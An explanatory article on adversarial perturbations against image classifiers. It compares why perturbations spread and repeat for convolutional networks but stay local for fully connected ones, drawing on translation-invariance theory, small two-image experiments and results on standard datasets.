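# Why adversarial perturbations spread and repeat in convolutional networks but stay local in fully connected ones

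## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how do the two kinds of network read an image?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually an image, computed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced that term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes a person could hardly see could make every image classifier they studied fail.

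In small experiments, how a perturbation looks depends on the kind of network under attack. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and perturbations against it cover the whole image, often as a repeated pattern. In a fully connected network, every unit has its own weight for every pixel, and perturbations stay mostly where the training images differed from each other. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) observed this contrast in networks trained on just two images, in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. They attributed it to translation invariance, which means that a convolutional network responds to a feature wherever it appears in the image, but they wrote that the link was still vague.

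### The perturbation and its budget

A computer stores a grey image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, for example on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If x is the image and δ the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. Some limit on δ is necessary, since otherwise an attacker could simply swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. This limit is the perturbation budget. A norm, which is a rule for expressing the size of all the pixel changes as one number, measures it:

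- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

These measures can give very different sizes for the same change. If we darken every pixel of a 224 by 224 grey image (50,176 pixels) by one of the 255 steps between white and black, the change has an l-infinity size of 1/255, or about 0.004, an l2 size of 0.88 and an l1 size of about 197. If we instead change only one pixel, by 88% of its range, the l2 size is the same, but the l-infinity size is 224 times as large and the l1 size is 1/224 as large.

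Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an l-infinity budget does not limit how many pixels change, and that no norm perfectly matches what people perceive as similar. The choice of norm also affects what the perturbation looks like.

### How attacks find a perturbation

Random noise within a small budget rarely fools a classifier, and simple arithmetic shows why. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The input gradient lists how fast a score changes as each pixel changes. In the simplest model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the input gradient is the list of weights.

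Suppose that each of the 50,176 weights has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If an attacker changes every pixel by 1/255 and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score moves by almost 2. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.009. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums that many tiny changes can add up to one large change in their output too.

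In a real network the input gradient varies from image to image, but backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, computes it efficiently. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss depends on the image only through the gap between the two class scores, so its gradient lies along the same line as the gradient of the gap.

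Three attacks matter for what follows. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel up or down by the full l-infinity limit ε:

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves the result back to the nearest point inside it. The Carlini-Wagner attack, in its l2 version, sets no budget in advance and instead searches for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer, by minimising

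‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is a penalty that falls to zero once the chosen class has the highest score, and the constant c balances the two aims.

The single-step method is fast but, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) points out, it always moves by a fixed amount and so leaves much of the permitted region unexplored. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued that PGD is the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, because runs from many random starting points ended at similar loss values. But a strong PGD attack may need up to thousands of steps, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

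The form of an attack step depends on which norm limits the perturbation, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the rule for all three norms. Under l-infinity, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the same magnitude. Under l2, it uses the gradient itself, so pixels with a larger gradient change more.

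### A fully connected layer and a convolutional layer

Both kinds of network work in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers by zero. What separates the two kinds is the matrix. Consider a row of five pixels, x1 to x5, and a layer with five outputs, h1 to h5. Row 1 of the matrix holds the weights for h1, row 2 those for h2, and so on:

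```
Fully connected            Convolutional

w11 w12 w13 w14 w15        b  c  0  0  0
w21 w22 w23 w24 w25        a  b  c  0  0
w31 w32 w33 w34 w35        0  a  b  c  0
w41 w42 w43 w44 w45        0  0  a  b  c
w51 w52 w53 w54 w55        0  0  0  a  b
```

The fully connected matrix has 25 weights, and training can set each one independently. Nothing in the matrix reflects that pixel 2 is next to pixel 3. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the layer could do exactly as well with its columns reordered to match.

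The convolutional matrix has only three independent weights, a, b and c, which together form a filter. Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. At the two ends, the filter extends past the edge of the image, and the layer treats the missing pixels as zeros (zero-padding). The zeros in the matrix make the layer local, since each output depends only on a pixel and its immediate neighbours. The repetition of a, b and c down the diagonals is a separate restriction called weight sharing, which means that the layer uses the same filter weights at every position.

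A locally connected layer has the first restriction but not the second. It keeps the zeros but has different filter weights at each position, which makes 13 weights in this example. The differences are much larger for full-sized images. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, gives a figure of about 10 trillion weights for a fully connected layer that turns a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into an output of the same size. By the textbook's formulas, a locally connected layer with filters of 3 by 3 pixels would need about 85 million weights, and a convolutional layer would need 81.

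A network with small filters can still respond to large patterns, because each added layer increases the number of pixels that an output depends on. With three-pixel filters, each output depends on five pixels after two layers and seven after three, and with enough layers it depends on the entire image.

The same matrices determine the input gradient. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) shows that backpropagating through a convolution means multiplying by the transposed matrix, whose rows are the original matrix's columns. In the fully connected layer, the column for pixel 3 holds five weights that appear nowhere else. In the convolutional layer, it holds c, b and a, as do the columns for pixels 2 and 4. Any perturbation that follows the gradient of a convolutional layer therefore uses the same few weights at every position away from the edges.

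### What happens when the image shifts

Weight sharing has a consequence for images that move. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, define two properties that people often confuse. A function f is translation equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount:

f(shifted image) = shifted f(image)

It is translation invariant if shifting the input leaves the output as it was:

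f(shifted image) = f(image)

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The layer is equivariant, meaning that when an object moves in the image, the response moves with it, except at the edges. To classify the object wherever it lies, the network must still discard its position. One way is global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) proposed as a replacement for the fully connected layers that usually came at the end of a convolutional network. It reduces each feature map to its average over all positions, which stays the same when the values move to different positions.

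As an example, Mouton and colleagues apply a filter with the weights 1, 0, 1 to a row of ten pixels. The table adds the averages to their example.

| Input | Output at every position | Average | Output at every second position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0.75 | 0 1 1 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0.75 | 0 0 2 2 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0.75 | 0 0 1 1 | 0.5 |

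When the filter visits every position, the output shifts with the input and the average stays at 0.75. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (2019) proves more generally that any stack of convolutional layers that skips no positions is translation invariant when followed by average pooling. But many networks skip positions to save computation. The distance between visited positions is called the stride. With a stride of 2, the output in the example no longer shifts with the input, and moving the input by one pixel doubles the average.

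Edges can also break translation invariance. In the five-pixel matrix above, a single bright pixel in the middle produces an average of (a + b + c)/5, but the same pixel at the left end produces (a + b)/5, because part of its response falls outside the row. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem in its theory by using circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the row at one end come back in at the other. Other convolutional networks have no global pooling and pass the full feature map to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each position and can treat the same feature differently in different places. A convolutional network is therefore not always translation invariant, and an explanation that relies on invariance needs to specify which network it is about.

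### Spread, repetitive and high-frequency patterns

Descriptions of perturbations often conflate three properties that can vary separately. A perturbation is spread if its energy (the sum of its squared changes) is distributed over most of the pixels, and localised if the energy is concentrated in a small region. It is repetitive if the same pattern recurs at regular distances. Its spatial frequency is how quickly it alternates across the image, so fine stripes have a high frequency and broad stripes a low one. The table gives examples for a 224 × 224 pixel image.

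| Perturbation | Where the energy lies | Repetitive? | Spatial frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel slightly darker | Spread | No | Zero |
| Light and dark stripes, each 28 pixels wide | Spread | Yes | Low (4 cycles across the image) |
| Light and dark stripes, each 1 pixel wide | Spread | Yes | The highest possible (112 cycles) |
| Independent random noise in every pixel | Spread | No | A mixture of all frequencies |
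| One dark stripe, 28 pixels wide | Localised | No | Mostly low |
| One changed pixel | Localised | No | All frequencies equally |

Uniform darkening is the clearest case of a perturbation that is spread out but not repetitive, since it contains no pattern that could recur. All of its energy is in the DC component, the zero-frequency part of an image, which Singla and colleagues compute as the sum of the pixel values divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For the earlier change of one grey step, the DC component is −0.88, and its magnitude equals the full l2 length of the perturbation. A pattern can also repeat over the whole image and contain little fine detail, as broad stripes do.

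The stripes that Benz and colleagues found in their convolutional network's perturbation are spread out and repetitive. Those properties alone do not make the stripes high-frequency, and the researchers analysed separately whether convolutional networks lean towards high frequencies.

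## What happens when both networks learn to tell just two images apart?

A classifier can learn from as little as one image per class. With only two images, every difference between the classes is visible at a glance, so anyone can check whether a perturbation lies where the images differ. In 2021, two groups of researchers built such problems, one from stripes and the other from dots.

### A vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe

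In *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, the workshop version of the paper introduced above, Benz, Zhang and colleagues used stripes to investigate a result they had found with photographs. They had attacked ten networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Six were convolutional and two were vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into square patches and learns how to relate them. With an l-infinity budget of only 0.3/255, PGD left the vision transformers wrong on 60% and 64% of the images, and the convolutional networks wrong on 86% to 94%.

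Large networks like these differ in size, training data and much else, so the researchers designed a far simpler test. Each class was a single 224 by 224 pixel image of a black stripe through the middle of a grey background, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on these two images, each with just under five million parameters so that size could not explain any difference between them.

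They then attacked each network with the l2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and with DDN (decoupled direction and norm), both of which look for a short perturbation. DDN follows the gradient, but after each step it resets the length of the perturbation, making it a little shorter if the image already fools the network and a little longer if it does not.

| Network | Parameters | l2 norm, Carlini-Wagner | l2 norm, DDN | Pattern of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation |
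|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 4.59 million | 12.55 | 13.91 | Stripes all over the image |
| Fully connected | 4.82 million | 25.06 | 25.39 | One stripe, mainly in the middle |
| Vision transformer | 4.88 million | 27.82 | 59.99 | Square patches |

A larger norm means a more robust network, since the attack had to change the image more. In the Carlini-Wagner column, the perturbation for the fully connected network is twice as large as the one for the convolutional network. The later version of the paper gives 17.36 instead of 13.91 for the convolutional network under DDN, which narrows the gap under that attack to a factor of about 1.5.

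All of these norms are upper limits, because an attack can miss a shorter perturbation. DDN evidently missed one against the vision transformer, since its perturbation is more than twice as long as the one the Carlini-Wagner attack found for the same network. The convolutional network ranks below the other two under both attacks. The order of the fully connected network and the transformer is less certain, because their norms differ by only about a tenth under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

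The perturbations are also large by the field's usual standards. On a grey image of this size with pixel values from 0 to 1, an l2 norm of 12.55 corresponds to a typical change of 0.056 per pixel, or 14 of the 255 steps between black and white. The same attack fooled the ten ImageNet networks with average norms between 0.30 and 0.47. Two stripes are easy to tell apart, and a network that has nothing else to learn can place its decision boundary far from both images. This is one reason to be careful about assuming that the same patterns appear in networks trained on photographs.

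According to Benz and colleagues, the perturbation in both the convolutional and the fully connected network adds stripes in the direction of the opposite class, so an image with a vertical stripe receives horizontal ones. In their account, the fully connected network was trained only on stripes in the middle and recognises them only there, so the attack has to put one there. The convolutional network recognises a stripe anywhere in the image, so stripes appear everywhere. They thought the square patches in the transformer's perturbation probably came from how that network divides its input.

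They concluded from this that translation invariance could partly account for the lower robustness of convolutional networks, but cautioned that the evidence came from a problem with two samples and that future work would have to establish the link. The workshop paper also doesn't report measuring how translation invariant the small convolutional network was. Nor does invariance alone explain why the stripes repeat, because if a stripe counts wherever it appears, a single one might serve the attacker just as well.

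### A white dot and a black dot

Singla and colleagues chose an even simpler pair of images, for which they could prove what happens. One image shows a white dot on a grey background and the other a black dot on the same background. They trained two networks on the pair, one fully connected and one convolutional. The convolutional network used circular padding and global average pooling, which make it fully invariant to circular shifts, a property they call shift invariance. They then used DDN to measure the distance from each training image to the nearest adversarial example, and repeated the experiment with images of different sizes.

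Grey pixels have the value 0, white 1 and black −1. The perturbations that fooled the fully connected network had an average l2 size close to 1, whatever the size of the image. For the convolutional network the average was about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, so the network became easier to fool as the image grew. A person would find this strange, since a wider grey border doesn't make the dot harder to see.

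The adversarial examples looked different too. In their workshop paper, Singla and colleagues show them for images of 225 pixels. The fully connected network's examples are grey with no recognisable dot, so it is debatable whether they count as adversarial examples. The convolutional network's examples look just like the originals, and the network assigns an image with a plainly visible white dot to the black-dot class.

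### What a translation-invariant weighted sum can measure

The simplest classifier that could tell the dots apart is a linear one, which compares a weighted sum of the pixels, the score, with a threshold. If the list of weights w has length 1, the difference between two images' scores equals the distance between them in the direction of w. The margin is the smallest such difference between images of different classes. If the threshold is in the middle of that gap, an attacker has to move an image by at least half the margin to cross it.

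Suppose the classifier only has to tell the two training images apart. It can put all its weight on the pixel with the dot. The white dot then scores 1 and the black dot −1, which gives a margin of 2.

Now suppose the classifier must also classify the dot correctly at every other position. A white dot at position i scores wᵢ and a black dot there scores −wᵢ, so every weight must be positive, and the smallest weight limits the margin. Because the squared weights must add up to 1, the best choice is to give every pixel the same weight, 1/√d, and the margin shrinks to 2/√d.

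Theorem 1 of Singla and colleagues extends this from dots to any two sets of images. Suppose a linear classifier must put every shifted copy of a training image in the same class as the original. Then it can separate the two classes only if every image in one class has a larger DC component than every image in the other. If it can, the largest possible margin is the smallest difference in DC component between an image of one class and an image of the other, and the classifier that reaches this margin gives all pixels the same weight. Its output therefore depends only on an image's mean brightness, not on where the contrast lies, what shape it has or how fine its detail is.

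The proof depends on averaging over shifts. If we add up all d circular shifts of an image x, each pixel value lands on each position exactly once, so the result is a uniform image. It follows that

average score of all shifts of x = DC(w) · DC(x)

where DC(w) is the DC component of the weights, computed as if they were an image. If all the shifts of x score below the threshold, so does their average, and if all the shifts of an image from the other class score above it, so does theirs. The two averages share the factor DC(w), so the images can only fall on different sides if their own DC components differ, and the order has to be the same for every pair.

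The size of the margin follows from the same formula. The lowest-scoring shift of an image cannot score above the average for that image, and the highest-scoring shift cannot score below it. The margin between the shifts of x₁ and the shifts of x₂ is therefore at most

DC(w) · (DC(x₂) − DC(x₁))

Among weight vectors of length 1, DC(w) reaches its maximum of 1 when all the weights are equal. Equal weights also give every shift of an image the same score, so the worst case equals the average and the margin reaches its limit.

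### The case of 784 pixels

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784 and √d = 28. The pixel values of the image with the white dot add up to 1. To bring a classifier with equal weights to its threshold, the attacker has to lower that sum to 0. The perturbation with the smallest l2 norm that does this darkens every pixel by 1/784, or about 0.0013, and its norm is √784 · 1/784 = 1/28, or about 0.036. If the image were stored in the usual 255 steps from black to white, each pixel would change by a sixth of a step, and rounding would remove the change.

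The classifier that uses only the dot has its threshold where the dot has turned grey. The attacker must lower that pixel by 1, which erases the dot. Changing any other pixel has no effect. The l2 distance is 28 times as large.

How much more robust this makes the fully connected network depends on the norm, as a short calculation with the same two classifiers shows:

| Smallest perturbation that reaches the threshold | Equal weights (translation invariant) | All weight on the dot |
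|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 | 1 |
| l-infinity norm | 1/784 ≈ 0.0013 | 1 |
| l1 norm | 1 | 1 |

The ratio is 784 in the l-infinity norm, but in the l1 norm it is 1, because the attacker must remove a total brightness of 1 to fool either classifier. The translation-invariant classifier is therefore weaker here against an attacker who may change many pixels slightly, but not against one whose total change is limited.

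The perturbation against the equal weights darkens the image uniformly, so it is spread out but not repetitive. A vertical and a horizontal stripe of equal size give an image the same mean brightness, so by Theorem 1 no translation-invariant linear classifier can separate them. An attack on a network that does separate them therefore has to target the stripes themselves. For dots in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the theory predicts that the fully connected network withstands a perturbation 224 times as long as the convolutional network does, but Benz and colleagues measured a factor of two.

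### From weighted sums to neural networks

Neural networks are not linear, so Theorem 1 does not apply to them directly. Singla and colleagues extended the analysis to neural networks for the dots by using a result about extremely wide networks. As the layers of a network become wider without limit, training it by gradient descent on the squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression. A kernel is a formula for how similar two images are, and kernel regression scores a new image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. The design of the network determines the formula, which researchers call the neural tangent kernel.

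Theorem 2 concerns two training images that are exact negatives of each other, x and −x, as the two dots are. By symmetry the two similarities receive equal and opposite weights, so the score of a new image z is proportional to

k(z, x) − k(z, −x)

For a fully connected network with two layers and no added constants, the kernel is

k(z, x) = (1/π) · [2 (z·x)(π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ]

where z·x is the sum of the products of matching pixels and φ is the angle between the two images, considered as vectors. Turning x into −x changes the angle to π − φ, which has the same sine. The second term therefore cancels in the difference, and so does everything in the first term that depends on the angle. What remains is 2 (z·x). So despite its nonlinear layer, the network ends up with a linear rule: it assigns z to the class of x if z·x is positive. For the dots, z·x is just the value of the pixel where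 the dot was.

The convolutional network in the theorem also has two layers, with global average pooling at the end. Its kernel compares every small patch of one image with every patch of the other, using the formula above, and averages the results. The same cancellation happens for each pair of patches. Because every patch of z meets every patch of x, each pixel of one image meets each pixel of the other equally often, and the total comes to

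(2q/d²) · (sum of the pixels of z) · (sum of the pixels of x)

where q is the number of pixels in a filter. The only thing about z that appears in this expression is its total brightness. The convolutional network has become the classifier with equal weights, and its margin is the difference between the DC components, 2/√d for the dots. The filter size q multiplies the score but does not move the boundary.

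The proof assumes a two-layer network with unlimited width and no constant terms, and the theorem covers only a pair of images that are negatives of each other. The pixels of x must also have a nonzero sum. If they add up to zero, the expression above is zero for every z, and this network cannot tell x from −x.

In the experiment, however, Singla and colleagues trained ordinary finite-width networks, which do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The distances that DDN found still followed the predicted 1/√d, and the team took this as a sign that the result is more general than its proof. That seems right for the dots, but it does not extend the theorem to images that differ in more than brightness, as most images do.

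### Does the gap appear on real images?

Singla and colleagues went on to test larger datasets, measuring how often a network still classifies images correctly when an attacker can add perturbations of up to a given size. Because these tests don't measure a perturbation's shape, even a clear result would show only that translation invariance makes a network easier to fool, not that it makes the perturbation spread or repeat.

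The first comparison used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. On these datasets, a fully connected network classifies unaltered images about as well as a simple convolutional one. The fully connected networks had one to three hidden layers, and the convolutional networks had one convolutional layer with circular padding and global average pooling. Under PGD attacks that limited the perturbation's l2 or l-infinity norm, the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy, especially when the attack allowed large perturbations. The attack took only ten steps from a single random start, so a stronger one might have lowered the accuracy of all the networks.

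To check that the two groups differed in translation invariance, the researchers computed a shift consistency score, the percentage of cases in which a network keeps its answer after a random shift of the image. A fully translation-invariant network scores 100. The fully connected networks scored between 16 and 21.

Fully connected and convolutional networks differ in more than invariance, so Singla and colleagues next trained a series of networks on MNIST that all had the same filter design, with 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the whole image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, and the network is a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. With circular padding, the filter can move, and more padding gives it more positions.

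| Circular padding (pixels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift consistency (%) | 18.06 | 18.08 | 15.13 | 21.67 | 29.83 | 38.40 | 71.45 | 97.80 |

The networks with higher consistency were less robust to both kinds of attack. This is the best-controlled evidence in the paper that invariance itself reduces robustness, since the networks share one design and the filters are never small. But it comes from one easy dataset and a very unusual kind of convolutional network. Consistency also hardly changes for the first 12 pixels of padding, so most of the variation comes from the last few networks in the series.

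The comparison is less clear-cut with larger networks. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, the researchers compared fully connected networks with ResNets, a widely used family of deep convolutional networks. The ResNets classified unaltered images much better but did worse under attack, particularly with large perturbation budgets.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, all the ResNets had a shift consistency above 75. AlexNet, an older convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers instead of global pooling, scored 34.79, and a fully connected network trained to use few of its connections scored 29.18. AlexNet and the fully connected network were less accurate than the ResNets to begin with, but their accuracy fell much more slowly as the attacks grew stronger.

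The results on ImageNet were similar. AlexNet had a consistency of 78.11, while the other convolutional networks were all above 85, and AlexNet was by far the most robust. Some researchers had blamed the weakness of modern networks on batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training. But AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalisation, which counts against that explanation. AlexNet differs from later networks in many ways, so this one outlier is not enough to establish which difference matters.

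Singla and colleagues also tested two vision transformers against two ResNets, all four of them pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet:

| Network | Shift consistency (%) | Robustness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 78.06 | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 83.51 | Higher |
| BiT-ResNet50x1 (convolutional) | 87.23 | Lower |
| BiT-ResNet101x1 (convolutional) | 88.31 | Lower |

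The order fits the hypothesis and agrees with what Benz and colleagues had found with photographs. But *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) argued that such comparisons had been unfair because the networks differed in training data, size and training method. When the two kinds of network shared a training setup, transformers were no more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipes reached similar robustness. If that is correct, the transformer results are weak evidence about translation invariance, and the evidence that it reduces robustness on real images comes mainly from the MNIST experiments.

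### Data on which the convolutional network is harder to fool

Whether invariance reduces robustness also depends on the data. Singla and colleagues showed this with two datasets of artificial signals, each signal 2,000 values long. In the first, each class contained n random signals, all orthogonal to one another, meaning that none contains any part of another. In the second, one class contained sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies, and the other contained those with even frequencies.

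Shifting affects the two versions differently. The shifted copies of a random signal are all different, and together they span the 2,000-dimensional space of possible signals. A translation-invariant network has to assign all of them to one class, so the two classes end up close together. But a shifted sine wave is only a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency. Both already belong to the class, so shifting adds no new dimensions.

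The table gives the average l2 distance to an adversarial example:

| Signals and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The fully connected network was two and a half to three and a half times as robust as the convolutional one with random signals, but the convolutional network was two or three times as robust with waves. So translation invariance does not always make a network easier to fool.

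The waves also show a limit of Theorem 1. A sine or cosine wave averages to zero over whole cycles, so every signal in both classes has the same DC component. No translation-invariant linear classifier could separate the classes, but the convolutional network separated them easily. A trained convolutional network can measure much more than brightness when the task requires it, and the flat perturbation in the dot experiment is a special case.

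In the dot example, the shifts increase the number of dimensions and also reduce the margin, so the example can't show which of the two matters. Singla and colleagues therefore made a third dataset, in which every signal in a class shares a common component of size p. This guarantees a margin of at least √2 · p, however many signals there are. They used only a fully connected network on this dataset because they could not control the margin for shifted copies.

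With no common component, the average distance to an adversarial example fell from 0.106 with 50 signals per class to 0.060 with 200. With p = 0.3, the distances were 0.181 and 0.170, so increasing the number of signals, and with it the dimension, made little difference. The tentative conclusion was that invariance reduces robustness when it adds dimensions to the data in a way that shrinks the margin.

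Research on other symmetries has not produced a general rule either. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks became less robust to adversarial attacks as they became more invariant to rotation. *Can We Have It All?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) found that as networks were trained on larger pixel-wise perturbations, they became less robust to spatial changes of the image. The paper also proposed training on gradually harder perturbations of both kinds to improve both types of robustness at once.

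By contrast, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that adding layers equivariant to rotation and changes of scale made ordinary convolutional networks more robust. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, these networks withstood the fast gradient sign method and PGD better than the standard ones, without any training on adversarial examples. The best design ran the ordinary and equivariant layers side by side and joined their outputs.

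The result does not directly contradict the earlier one, because equivariant layers preserve information about an object's orientation, whereas an invariant network discards it. Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, but its central theorem shows only that the gradient of the margin has the same length for an image and its transformed copies. A network could satisfy this and still be equally fragile on all of them.

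## Why does a fully connected network's perturbation stay in one place, and when does it not?

A perturbation's required size and its location in the image are separate questions. In a fully connected network, the perturbation's location depends largely on how gradient descent changes the first layer's weights.

### From training images to the input gradient

Each unit in the first layer has one weight for every pixel and computes a weighted sum

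z = w·x + b

where x is the image, w is the list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. During training, backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes as z changes. This number, e, is the unit's error signal. Since z contains each weight multiplied by its own pixel, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is e·x. A training step with learning rate η therefore replaces w with

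w − η · e · x

In other words, each step adds a multiple of the training image to the weights. After any number of steps on the training images x₁ to xₙ, the weights are

w = w₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

where w₀ holds the initial weights, usually small random numbers, and each coefficient a adds up the steps on one image.

The pixels affect the network's output only through these units, so the input gradient is a weighted sum of the units' weights and has the same form:

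input gradient = mixture of initial weights + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

Later layers change the coefficients but not the form, however many there are. With two training images of 50,176 pixels each, the learned part of the gradient for any input depends on only two numbers, c₁ and c₂. The rest of the gradient comes from the initial weights.

If a pixel is zero in every training image, the gradient for its weights is always zero, so no training step changes them. This holds even for Adam, a training method that rescales the step for each weight separately, although with Adam the learned part is no longer an exact combination of training images.

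### An example with four pixels

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels in which the outer two are always blank, like the border around a centred digit. Image A has a bright dot at pixel 2, and image B has one at pixel 3. A single unit without a bias learns to output 1 for A and −1 for B, with a learning rate of 0.5. The loss is half the squared error, so its derivative with respect to the output z is e = z − target.

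| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Initial weights | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| After one step on A | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| After one step on B | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| After many steps | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The last row is also the input gradient. The perturbation with the smallest l2 norm that lowers image A's score from 1 to the threshold of 0 changes the pixels by −0.05, −0.49, 0.49 and 0.10. It dims A's dot and brightens the pixel where B has its dot. About 98% of its energy lies in these two middle pixels. The perturbation is localised because the differences between the training images are localised.

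The white and black dot images in Singla and colleagues' paper are an extreme case because their background is zero, so the learned part of the gradient can be nonzero only at the dot. This agrees with the linear rule in their Theorem 2, which describes the smallest-norm solution, where no initial weights are left over.

### Why a grey background can cancel out

The stripes of Benz and colleagues need one more step, because black and grey cannot both be zero. Suppose black is 0, grey is 0.5, and the coefficients of the vertical and horizontal images are v and h.

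| Part of the image | Vertical image | Horizontal image | Learned part of the gradient | If h = −v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5(v + h) | 0 |
| Vertical stripe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5h | −0.5v |
| Horizontal stripe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| Where the stripes cross | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The background drops out if the two coefficients are equal and opposite. This should be roughly true as long as the same units respond to both images, because training pushes the two images' scores in opposite directions. A unit whose output is zero for an image gets no error signal from it. But the images are the same over most of their area, so most units that respond to one should also respond to the other. If each stripe took up an eighth of the width, this share would be about 84% at random initialisation.

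The calculation explains why the perturbation stays in the middle, but only partly predicts its shape. It predicts a cross, with the attack drawing the opposite stripe and fading the existing one equally strongly, whereas Benz and colleagues describe only one stripe. This mismatch isn't surprising, because their network had several layers and the cancellation is only approximate, though the derivation doesn't explain it.

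### Initial weights in unused pixels

In the four-pixel example, the weights on the blank pixels stay at their initial values of 0.1 and −0.2. An l2 attack barely changes those pixels, but the fast gradient sign method changes all four pixels by the same amount. Half of the perturbation's energy is therefore on blank pixels, where the random initial weights determine the perturbation's sign. So a fully connected network's perturbation can cover the whole image even if the training images differ only in the middle.

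Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved how large this leftover part can be. Their network has m hidden units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, and the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The images have d pixels, but the training images all lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. A pixel that is blank in every training image is one such direction, and so is any weighted combination of pixels that always sums to zero in those images.

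The weights keep their initial values in the unused directions, for the same reason as in the derivation above. If k of the m units respond to an image, the part of the input gradient in those directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

and at most twice that. With 784 pixels, half of them unused, and half of the units responding, the length is between 0.35 and 0.71. An image of this size with pixel values around 1 has a length of about 28. If the network gives it a score of 3 and the gradient stays the same along the way, a perturbation of length 4 to 9 in the blank pixels would bring the score to zero.

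The gradient may change, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a successful perturbation exists. It lies along the same line for every image, with opposite signs for the two classes, so it is a universal perturbation up to sign and length. It is a sum of the units' random initial weights in the unused directions. If those directions are blank pixels, the perturbation looks like noise covering the blank area, with no repeated pattern.

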